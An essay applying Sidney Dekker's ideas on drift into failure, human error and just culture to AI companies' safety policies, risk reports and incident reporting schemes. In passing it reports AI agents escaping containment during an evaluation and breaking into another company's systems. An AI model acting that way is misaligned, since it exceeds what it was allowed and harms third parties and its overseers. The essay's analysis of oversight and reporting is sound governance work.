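# Sidney Dekker's Ideas on Drift, Blame and Just Culture in AI Safety and Governance Writing

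## What Dekker argues, and how he differs from Vaughan, Perrow and Leveson

Sidney Dekker is a safety scientist at Griffith University in Brisbane who studies how organizations fail and how they treat the people involved. After becoming a full professor, he learned to fly the Boeing 737 and worked part-time as an airline pilot, according to the biography in his book *Just Culture*. Many of his cases come from aviation. Three ideas run through his work. Drift into failure is his account of how an organization moves towards an accident through small steps that each seem reasonable under competition and scarcity. The new view of human error is that a mistake is a symptom of trouble in the system around the person who made it. In a just culture, people can report errors without fear of unfair punishment while remaining accountable. Writers on AI safety and governance have taken up all three ideas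 because AI companies compete to build poorly understood technology, and because when it fails, somebody has to decide how to treat the people who built, reported on or operated it.

### Drift into failure

The idea of drift predates Dekker's use of it. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described organizations as working within the boundaries of economic failure, unmanageable workload and unsafe operation. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching text, explains that managers push work away from economic failure, workers push it away from overload, and the two pressures together move it towards the safety boundary, which is hard to locate before an accident.

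Dekker's 2011 book *Drift into Failure* names five conditions under which this happens, and *Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) restates them. The first is scarcity and competition, which press people to trade safety against production in thousands of everyday decisions. They learn quickly what a decision saved but hardly ever how much it reduced safety. The second is that people move in small steps. Each step departs only slightly from what they accepted before, and they take the lack of an accident so far as evidence that the next one is safe. The third is sensitivity to initial conditions, which means that a minor early decision can have large effects later. Dekker's example is NASA's reclassification of foam strikes on the Space Shuttle from a flight-safety issue to a maintenance issue, a bureaucratic change that eventually contributed to the loss of Columbia in 2003. The fourth is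 unruly technology, whose parts engineers can model in isolation but which repeatedly behaves in ways they didn't expect once in use. The fifth is the contribution of the protective structure. Regulators, boards and committees work under pressures of their own, can come to share the operator's idea of what is normal, and then help to make a growing risk look legitimate.

Dekker illustrates the process with the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261. In January 2000 the airliner, an MD-80, fell into the Pacific off California after the trim system in its tail broke. In that system, a motor turns a vertical jackscrew, and a nut travelling along the screw moves the whole horizontal tail. The thread bears about 5,000 pounds in flight and wears away without enough grease. Mechanics lubricated the screw and performed an "end-play check", which measures the play between nut and screw to show how much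 the thread has worn. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker reconstructs how the intervals between lubrications and between checks grew.

| Year | Flight hours between lubrications | Flight hours between end-play checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s (manufacturer's advice) | 300 to 350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | unchanged |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | unchanged |
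| 1994 | 1,600 | unchanged |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

The lubrication interval grew roughly eightfold, but no single step after 1985 lengthened it by more than about 60 per cent. The last step also replaced the flight-hour limit with an eight-month limit, so the number of flight hours between lubrications now depended on how much the airline flew. There were ordinary reasons for these changes, as lubrication every 300 hours could ground an aircraft every few weeks. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators worked out the maintenance guidance, the regulator agreed to the longer gaps between end-play checks, and in Dekker's account nobody broke a rule.

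In 1997 mechanics in Oakland measured the play on the accident aircraft at 0.040 inch, exactly the permitted maximum. Six days and several shift changes later, after a second measurement showed less play, the airline released the aircraft without replacing the parts, which Oakland did not have in stock. Nobody had to keep a record of such measurements, so nobody could track the wear over time.

Dekker concludes from this case that even a just culture would not have brought the maintenance problems to light, which is hard to square with his work on reporting. Before 1985 a missed check at 2,500 hours might have counted as an incident, but by 1996 the official schedule allowed nearly four times as long. Mechanics greased the screw at night from the basket of a lift truck, through panels barely large enough for one hand, and they had nothing to report because they always worked that way. In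 very safe industries, he argues, "incidents do not precede accidents. Normal work does." People report only what they still regard as abnormal, and drift changes what they regard as abnormal. He makes the claim for industries as safe as Western commercial aviation, and it is less convincing where serious incidents are still frequent.

### The new view of human error

The official report on flight 261 listed deficiencies in the airline's maintenance and the regulator's oversight. Dekker does not deny them, but he asks why nobody saw them as deficiencies before the crash. This question is behind his new view of error.

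In *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, Dekker contrasts a new view of human error with an old one. On the old view, which he calls "The Bad Apple Theory" in his handbook *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, systems are basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to them. An investigation can stop once it has found the error, and safety improves through selection, training, procedures, automation and discipline. On the new view, an investigation starts with the error. Systems contain conflicting goals, people create safety by reconciling those goals in practice, and their errors are connected to the tools, tasks and surroundings they work with. Dekker traces this approach to Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who in 1947 analysed 460 "pilot error" experiences and related them to features of the aircraft controls.

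The old view has lasted. In *The complexity of failure*, Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011) cite Richard Holden's count of US aviation accidents investigated between 1999 and 2006. Investigators attributed 96 per cent of them in large part to the flight crew, and in 81 per cent they reported people as the only cause.

Part of the explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by an outcome that the person deciding could not know. Once investigators know how events ended, they see a path leading there and wonder how anyone could have missed it. A related outcome bias makes the same act look more blameworthy the worse its consequences. Dekker and colleagues give the example of traffic laws that require drivers to choose a speed at which they can stop before any obstacle. Under such a law, a driver who collides with an obstacle was by definition going too fast. The same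 reasoning can be applied to procedures. Dekker cites research finding that aircraft mechanics could not complete a third of their jobs if they followed the formal procedures. An investigator who looks for violations after a crash will therefore find them, but would also have found them if there had been no crash.

Dekker's remedy is to reconstruct the situation as it looked from inside. He relies on the principle of local rationality, taken from the economist Herbert Simon, which holds that what people do has to make sense to them given their knowledge, goals and understanding at the time. He asks whether similar practitioners in the same position would have found the action sensible. If they would not, Dekker suggests sabotage or psychiatric disorder, both very rare. These explanations leave out a good deal, including the manager who knowingly gambles with other people's safety for a bonus.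 That choice also makes sense locally, so the principle can explain conduct without settling whether it was acceptable.

### Just culture

Industries that want staff to report incidents have usually tried to draw a line between acts they will punish and acts they won't. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, defines a just culture as one that does not punish staff for acts in keeping with their experience and training but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, objects that culpability is a judgment people make after the event and cannot be determined from the act alone, so he asks who gets to draw the line. The usual decision trees depend on whether someone knowingly violated a safe procedure, but workers adapt procedures all the time, and whether an adaptation was a violation is the point in dispute. Definitions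 of negligence depend on words such as "reasonable" and "prudent", which somebody must interpret.

The answer affects what people are willing to report. A 2003 European Union directive bars states from prosecuting people who file incident reports, except in cases of gross negligence, and each state's own courts decide what counts as gross negligence. Dekker cites a 50 per cent fall in incident reports after the prosecution of Dutch air traffic controllers over a near miss. The figure comes from a controllers' magazine and concerns a single episode, though a Europe-wide Eurocontrol survey also found that the threat of judicial involvement discouraged reporting. In New Zealand, pilots began to disable their cockpit voice recorders after prosecutors obtained the recording from a fatal crash.

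Dekker considers several alternatives to the ordinary prosecutor and finds a weakness in most of them. A prosecutor placed inside the aviation regulator knows the work, but the regulator may want to hide its own part in an accident. A professional disciplinary board has expertise, but may sacrifice a colleague to keep outsiders away. Within organizations, he wants a safety department outside the line of management to handle incidents, with the practitioner's peers involved in decisions that affect the practitioner. These proposals cover procedure, but whoever judges the practitioner's conduct also needs a standard for what is acceptable, and Dekker says much less about that.

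Dekker argues that people can be held accountable without being blamed. In one of his cases, New Zealand charged a surgeon with manslaughter after three patients died. The deaths could also point to missing quality control, or to a hospital that gave the surgeon medical students instead of junior staff. Treating the deaths as a crime makes accountability retributive, while treating them as an organizational problem makes it forward-looking, because people are then accountable for carrying out the changes.

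The third edition of Dekker's *Just Culture* develops the contrast into one between retributive and restorative justice. In a retributive response, people ask which rule someone broke, who did it and what the consequences should be, while in a restorative response they ask who was hurt, what they need and whose obligation it is to meet that need. A restorative response can require a great deal of an offender, including facing the people harmed.

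### Can such accidents be foreseen and prevented?

Dekker's explanation of why people stop noticing risk draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan. She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket on an unusually cold launch day. *Rasmussen and practical drift* recounts that the rings had been damaged on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, although the design allowed for no joint failures. Engineers tracked the damage, managers approved waivers, and both came to regard it as tolerable because nothing worse followed. Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has yet happened. Dekker makes it one ingredient of drift and places it in the context of the market, the regulator and the committees. The diagnosis did not prevent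 a repetition at NASA, where investigators of the Columbia accident found much the same pattern in the handling of foam strikes.

Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, was more pessimistic about prevention. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room light led operators to believe it had closed. Another instrument led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. The individual failures were modest, but nobody had anticipated how they would combine. Perrow attributed such accidents to complex interactions between parts and to tight coupling, which means that processes cannot wait and leave little slack for recovery. He held that occasional accidents are unavoidable in a system with both properties, however well people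 run it. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more interactions. Unlike an accident caused by drift, a normal accident needs no long decline beforehand.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In her safety control structure, each level, from regulators through managers to operators, imposes limits on the level below. Each level needs feedback and an accurate picture of what it controls. Dekker applies her model to flight 261, where the original 300-hour limit loosened as experience accumulated, and the absence of jackscrew incidents falsely suggested to the committees that their control was working. He adds that the levels are the analyst's construction, and that members of a maintenance committee would probably not see themselves as above or below anyone. Leveson is the most confident of the four about prevention. In *Engineering a Safer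 World* (2011), she holds that migration towards higher risk is predictable, and that designers can prevent it or operators can detect it through leading indicators.

Dekker's answer lies between hers and Perrow's. He calls accidents a normal by-product of doing business under scarcity, which sounds like Perrow, but he also writes that drift "does not mean that failure is inevitable". Dekker and colleagues argue that people in complex systems can assess the probabilities of outcomes but never be certain of them. For prevention, Dekker recommends keeping some slack, treating small steps as reversible experiments, and bringing in people from other workplaces to question what insiders call normal. He distrusts compliance with fixed rules and writes that complex systems "cannot in principle be regulated". He wants to replace the regulator with a body that evolves alongside the organization and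 works out where its small steps might lead.

Dekker supports these measures by argument and describes no case in which they stopped a drift. They also depend on outsiders, and he himself says that outsiders such as regulators tend to adopt the insiders' view. Leveson's approach is easier to check, though an airline could use both. For flight 261, her approach would have meant a fixed maximum interval between lubrications, a record of every end-play measurement, and a review whenever parts wore faster than predicted. Under Dekker's approach, mechanics from another airline would have watched the lubrication being done at night.

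### Drift from what?

The idea that an organization has drifted assumes a point from which it departed. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) criticizes that assumption, arguing that explanations by drift presuppose a predefined rational and optimal way of deciding, then treat what operators or managers did as a violation of it. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel has a different objection. He argues that variation in how people work is normally a drift to success, in which they learn to handle uncertainty. Long (2025), in *Fallibility Realised is NOT 'Drift into Failure'*, complains that people count an uneventful period as success and discover the drift only after something goes wrong.

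Dekker concedes part of this. According to *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, a reader's notes on the 2011 book, he accepts that drift is visible only in retrospect or from outside. He also denies that rules are fixed markers, since organizations keep revising them as they learn, so the charge that he believes in one optimal procedure does not fit him well. But he does speak of departures from accepted norms, and the size of a departure depends on the norm chosen. In the case of flight 261, he measures the growth in the interval between end-play checks from 2,500 hours, the schedule Alaska Airlines used before 1985, and finds that it nearly quadrupled. Measured from the manufacturer's 3,600 hours, it grew by a factor of about 2.7.

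Anyone could have calculated the increase in 1996 from either starting point, but it could be called a "failure" only in hindsight. Airlines also lengthen maintenance intervals when parts prove durable, and the two kinds of extension look the same in the records. To distinguish a justified extension from a failure, people would have needed a record of how fast the thread was wearing, but neither the airline nor the manufacturer had asked the mechanics to keep one.

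## Drift into failure applied to competing AI companies

While most writing on AI risk concerns systems that may become too capable to control, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines the companies that build them. It argues that these companies work under the same pressures that preceded the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters. A company could therefore carry out every evaluation and red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and still move towards a catastrophe, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Barkett and colleagues describe competent people who sincerely believe that what they are doing is safe. They reject the model of the "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the advantages and disadvantages of breaking a safety rule.

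### What comes from Vaughan and what from Dekker

Most of this framework is Vaughan's. The central term, the contrast with the amoral calculator and one of the four mechanisms discussed below come from her work on NASA. Barkett and colleagues cite Dekker three times. They credit him with adding "a temporal dimension", the idea that under sustained competition an organization moves in small steps towards the boundary of safe operation, and each adaptation makes the next one easier to justify. They also cite him beside Vaughan for the list of mechanisms, and for the advice that each new generation of models needs its own safety evidence.

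Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* had already applied drift to AI on a much larger scale. It covers Dekker's model in two paragraphs, after Rasmussen's and Leveson's, and takes from it the idea of "decrementalism", a series of small changes that each seem harmless but together degrade safety. It discusses competitive pressure under Leveson's model, where such pressure may lead employees to skip safety checks and then conclude that they never needed them. A section titled "Drift into Failure and Existential Risks" then extends drift from organizations to civilization. In its main example, an AI race leads a company to spend less on information security, a powerful model leaks, and somebody uses it to release a deadly pathogen.

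That is a combination of separate misfortunes, and it could happen even if nobody had grown used to a risk. In Dekker's account, people accept each step because the last one did no harm. The textbook keeps the idea that small things add up but leaves out most of his explanation of why people let them add up, so its advice is general. It recommends broad interventions alongside technical research.

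The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea more narrowly in a December 2025 essay, to companies that trust unreliable model output. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), connects the essay with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Willison wonders whether anyone will care about the weakness until it causes economic harm that makes headlines. The standard people are deviating from is at least clear here, since security engineers have long known that a program should not act on untrusted input.

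### The four mechanisms

The 737 MAX is the closest of the three historical cases to the situation of AI companies because it began as a response to a rival's product. After Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing chose to modify the 737 rather than design a new aircraft, which was faster and cheaper and spared airlines expensive simulator training. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when it pitched up too steeply. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing extended its authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Faulty sensor data then triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

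Boeing employees acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had done much of the safety analysis, and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. Commercial competition, small steps and a regulator that had come to trust the company are among Dekker's conditions for drift, so his account fits the case at least as well as Vaughan's does.

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in the historical cases and look for each in AI companies. Production pressure comes from competition among a handful of companies and from the rivalry between the United States and China. As at NASA, they argue, people who urge caution now have to overcome those who want to go faster, when it should be the other way round. Their evidence for this reversal is thin, because three of the four works they cite appeared between 2014 and 2018, years before the present commercial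 race, and could only offer predictions about the effects of such a race.

False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. AI companies test a model on benchmarks and release it, and if nothing terrible happens, they conclude that both the model and the tests are sound. Barkett and colleagues say the danger is no longer hypothetical, pointing to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another company's systems. At least one company has rejected this inference in writing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, attributes the safety of its earlier models to their limited abilities and warns that the company may need safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". This warning does not show how people decide when a release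 is due, but it makes the mistake harder to make unknowingly.

Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for how division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from the people who could act on it. The main evidence for it at AI companies is a series of public departures by safety researchers, including Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders of OpenAI. Leike, however, was an executive as well as head of alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend. An executive who resigns because the company puts products before safety probably disagrees with leaders who know about the problem. That would be production pressure rather than structural secrecy. Barkett and colleagues add that several of the researchers' first-hand accounts describe standards eroding as one release after another did no visible harm. Such accounts would be much better evidence of drift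 than the departures themselves, and Barkett and colleagues propose to study them systematically.

They consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. AI companies write their own safety policies, run the evaluations and decide whether they have complied, much as Boeing's staff certified its aircraft. The comparison is fair, but "erosion" is the wrong word, because the FAA had real authority to lose, whereas AI companies started with almost no outside oversight and now have a little more. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI has issued a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with these requirements.

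### The proposed remedies

Since normalization works through people who follow the rules, Barkett and colleagues expect little from new rules alone. They would let safety teams stop a release and have them report to someone other than the managers who want to ship. Before each release, staff would write out a plausible chain of decisions that could end in failure. Managers would answer safety objections in writing. A company would treat earlier releases "as precedent rather than proof", and would release a new model in stages, moving to the next stage only with evidence that it was safe to do so. Outside the companies, they want no-fault reporting, evaluators who do not depend on developers for access or money, and investigations like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its findings in full. They also want more funding for interpretability, the study of how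 models work internally.

Several of these remedies are rules, so the warning about rules applies to them too. Managers could answer objections as routinely as NASA's managers approved waivers for damaged O-rings. Staged release is the closest to Dekker's advice to treat small steps as reversible experiments, but it also settles who has to prove what before the next step, which his advice does not.

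### What counts as deviance?

Vaughan could name the standard NASA departed from, because the booster design allowed for no joint failures. AI companies have no mature standard like this. Barkett and colleagues think this makes matters worse, because common practice becomes the baseline and nobody perceives a departure. They may be right, but the lack of a standard also makes the theory difficult to refute, because both relaxing a rule and never having had one count as normalization.

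One possible baseline for measuring drift is a company's own earlier commitments. Anthropic first published its policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the original version called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. This resembles the lengthening of the jackscrew lubrication interval before the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261, which was also done for ordinary reasons. But three months was a first guess in a new field, so the longer interval may have been an improvement. Only measuring the underlying risk could show whether it was, as a record of thread wear would have done for the jackscrew.

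A mechanic can measure wear in thousandths of an inch, but comparable measurements are harder to make for AI. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, although passing does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

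The historical cases cannot fill this gap. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them exhaustively, which happens after disasters. They concede that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If every industry examined has these dynamics, including some very safe ones, finding them at an AI company does little to show how likely an accident is there. Boeing and the FAA had worked together for decades, generally with success, before the 737 MAX.

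Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI companies are much more aware of such dangers than NASA was and employ substantial teams to study them. This matters, but perhaps not much, since NASA lost Columbia seven years after Vaughan published her book on Challenger.

### Learning or normalization?

Organizations also change their rules when they learn, and Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence fits this explanation too. They propose a partial test. If a company is learning, it should revise its safety policy after new safety information appears, and it should qualify or strengthen its thresholds. If it is normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let the company adjust to its rivals should become entrenched. Applying the test to three revisions only illustrates it. A full study would compare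 every revision by every company with dated lists of safety findings and competitors' moves.

In April 2025, OpenAI released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. The new version gave AI self-improvement its own category, with a commitment to halt development at the critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements, which in practice means lowering them, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, announce the change and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement, presented the revision as the product of the company's own testing and outside advice. Fortune (2025)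 reported criticism of the competitor clause, and The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

Under the proposed test, the new category looks like learning, while the competitor clause looks like normalization. The clause deserves attention even if OpenAI never invokes it. OpenAI would judge an adjustment against a level of risk that a rival had already raised. If another rival then raised it further, OpenAI could adjust again under the same conditions, starting from the level its first adjustment had made acceptable. The airline Dekker describes lengthened its maintenance intervals in much the same way.

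In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The previous version (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also cites ambiguous test results and a political climate hostile to regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the revision as abandoning many previous commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow,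 but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

Of the three, this is the clearest case for normalization, because the central promise became weaker and competition was a large part of the reason. The timing fits less well, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" and so was preparing for a competitive event, not reacting to one. It also took on new duties, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months. Above all, people in Vaughan's account stop noticing that they have departed from a standard, whereas Anthropic deliberately weighed costs and benefits, announced its departure and argued for it. One can object to how it weighed them, but a deliberate calculation is closer to the kind of explanation that Barkett and colleagues set aside.

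In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in version 3.4. It treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. The revision specified that AI assistance does not count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic had also guaranteed all staff with regular clearance access to its unredacted risk reports, but now guarantees access to at least 200 employees. It promised to disclose when it redacts the public version. It attributed the new threshold to further discussion, and the reduced access to sensitive information and the company's growth. The test is inconclusive here because some changes loosen the commitments while others tighten them, and Anthropic does not attribute them to a safety finding or a rival.

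### The August risk report and the training delay

The way Anthropic then applied this threshold is better evidence of drift than the wording. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which the nonprofit evaluator METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

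METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models concerned was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, a METR researcher who did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

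A result just inside the limit resembles the last measurements of the jackscrew on flight 261. But the airline's limit was at least set by an outside party, while Anthropic defined the threshold, made the estimate and chose the wording itself.

Competition also affected what outsiders could learn. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. This redaction connects production pressure to secrecy more directly than anything Barkett and colleagues offer. But METR could detect the understatement only because Anthropic had shown it the private report. Barkett and colleagues would want evaluators to have such access whether or not the company agreed. Outside review had already had some effect in May, when METR (2026) reviewed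 the February risk report and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

The August report also described a less ambiguous failure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, mentions an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Dekker would expect such a gap to go unnoticed for months, as this one did. But Anthropic then published it and reassessed the risk, which organizations in his account do not usually do.

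In November 2026 Anthropic acted against its competitive interest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explained that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make it up (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

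Anthropic stopped without an incident to point to, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that those who urge caution must prove their case. But a delay does not rule out drift. NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times before Challenger, and Barkett and colleagues count those delays among the sources of pressure to launch. Anthropic also decides for itself what the higher standard requires and whether it has met it. If the security work is unfinished in January, what Anthropic does then will be more informative than the delay.

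## Just culture applied to AI incident reporting and whistleblowing

One remedy for drift that Barkett and colleagues propose is no-fault reporting, in which an organization learns from a report instead of punishing the person who made it. This is close to Dekker's just culture, but the most direct borrowing of just culture for AI came four years earlier. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adapts seven lessons from Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. The seventh, "Blame is the enemy of safety", is Leveson's, but Dobbe takes the remedy for it from Dekker's *Just Culture*. Dobbe argues that accountability is unclear for many AI systems, which invites finger-pointing and distracts from how accidents happen.

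### Three steps and a skipped test

Dobbe condenses Dekker's advice into three steps. First, the organization designs a process for dealing with accidents and apparently risky acts. It keeps this process separate from performance reviews, explains how reviewers will reach their judgments, and allows appeals. Second, it decides who takes part, so that the reviewers are impartial and at least one knows the work. Third, it decides who chooses the reviewers, because staff have little reason to accept a process imposed by management.

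Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers after a release that a colleague skipped a required safety test. Under the first step, the engineer can tell a safety office that has no influence over anyone's pay or promotion, and the colleague knows beforehand what the office will ask and how to contest its findings. Under the second, the reviewers include someone who runs such tests and someone from outside the product team. They might find that the release schedule allowed two days for a test that takes four. Disciplining the colleague would then leave the next tester with the same problem. Under the third, staff and managers have agreed in advance how to pick reviewers, so the head of product cannot choose friendly ones afterwards.

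The case becomes harder if the head of product ordered the team to skip the test. The reviewers then have to judge someone who may have power over their careers, and the company's leaders can ignore what they find. Dobbe's own example, aviation, has the same weakness. The industry was famous for its safety culture, yet Boeing bypassed checks on the 737 MAX under competitive pressure. Dobbe concludes that organizations need a strong safety culture and leaders who maintain it. This is sound advice, but it only helps if leaders want such a culture.

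Reporting also depends on someone noticing a problem. If the team skips the test before every release, the engineer may see nothing to report, like the mechanics who greased the jackscrew on the aircraft of flight 261. But Dekker made that argument about industries where serious incidents are rare. AI companies had several in the summer of 2026 alone, so a reporting system would have plenty to collect.

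### The aviation model

Most proposals for no-fault reporting in AI draw on aviation practice, not on Dekker. Their usual model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes voluntary reports from pilots and other aviation workers. In the essay *Safe for Whom?* (CircleID, August 2026), Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes filing a report after briefly entering controlled airspace without permission. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished a clearance from an instruction to stay out. No harm followed, but the confusion could have been dangerous in other circumstances. Accascina reported it because the report went to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, and because prompt filing brought limited immunity for an inadvertent violation.

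Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined how nine industries in the United States collect incident reports, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. A country that wants both may need separate systems. Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the gold standard of voluntary reporting. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA removes identifying details from them, and the aviation regulator can use them for enforcement only in exceptional cases. The main text of the study cites Leveson but not Dekker.

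Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would take to an arrangement like ASRS, the aviation reporting system run by NASA. The US railway regulator set up a close copy, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some other aviation reporting programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Wei and Heim also worry that AI companies might capture their regulators if the two became as close as airlines and aviation regulators are.

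The evidence that protection from punishment raises reporting is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them, but the survey did not measure whether physicians filed more. The volume of reports to ASRS shows that many people report when protected, but not how many would have reported without protection. Dekker cites a Dutch case in which incident reports fell after air traffic controllers were prosecuted. This is closer to a before-and-after measurement, but it covers the removal of protection rather than its introduction.

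The case for leniency towards individuals rests mostly on plausible reasoning and long practice, but measurements support a strict reporting duty for companies. Wei and Heim describe research on US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then kept quiet even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1 per cent.

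*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. This suggests that individual reports matter even at companies that monitor their systems automatically. The paper also notes that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. It treats how to support voluntary reporting as an open problem and does not cite Dekker.

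### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organizations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE would confidentially collect AI security incidents and near misses, notify the organizations affected, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly, and publish recommendations. Its founding announcement, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), names ASRS as a model and describes the analysis as "focused on learning rather than blame", but does not mention Dekker.

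Members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They would have 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to legal and security constraints. They would also have to keep detailed records of what went wrong (Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026)). The alliance had more than 120 members within about a week of its launch, including Hugging Face, but SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. As with the railways, a voluntary system collects little information from companies that stay outside it. SAFE is still a draft, listed as a request for comments on the alliance's website (Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to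 be built in the open*).

Accascina thinks the comparison with ASRS is sound but finds no equivalent of NASA in the proposal. Participating organizations would run the exchange, and governments could only observe. Accascina wants public institutions to help define what counts as an incident, and suggests keeping reports confidential while making their lessons public, with narrow exceptions that someone outside the company involved can review.

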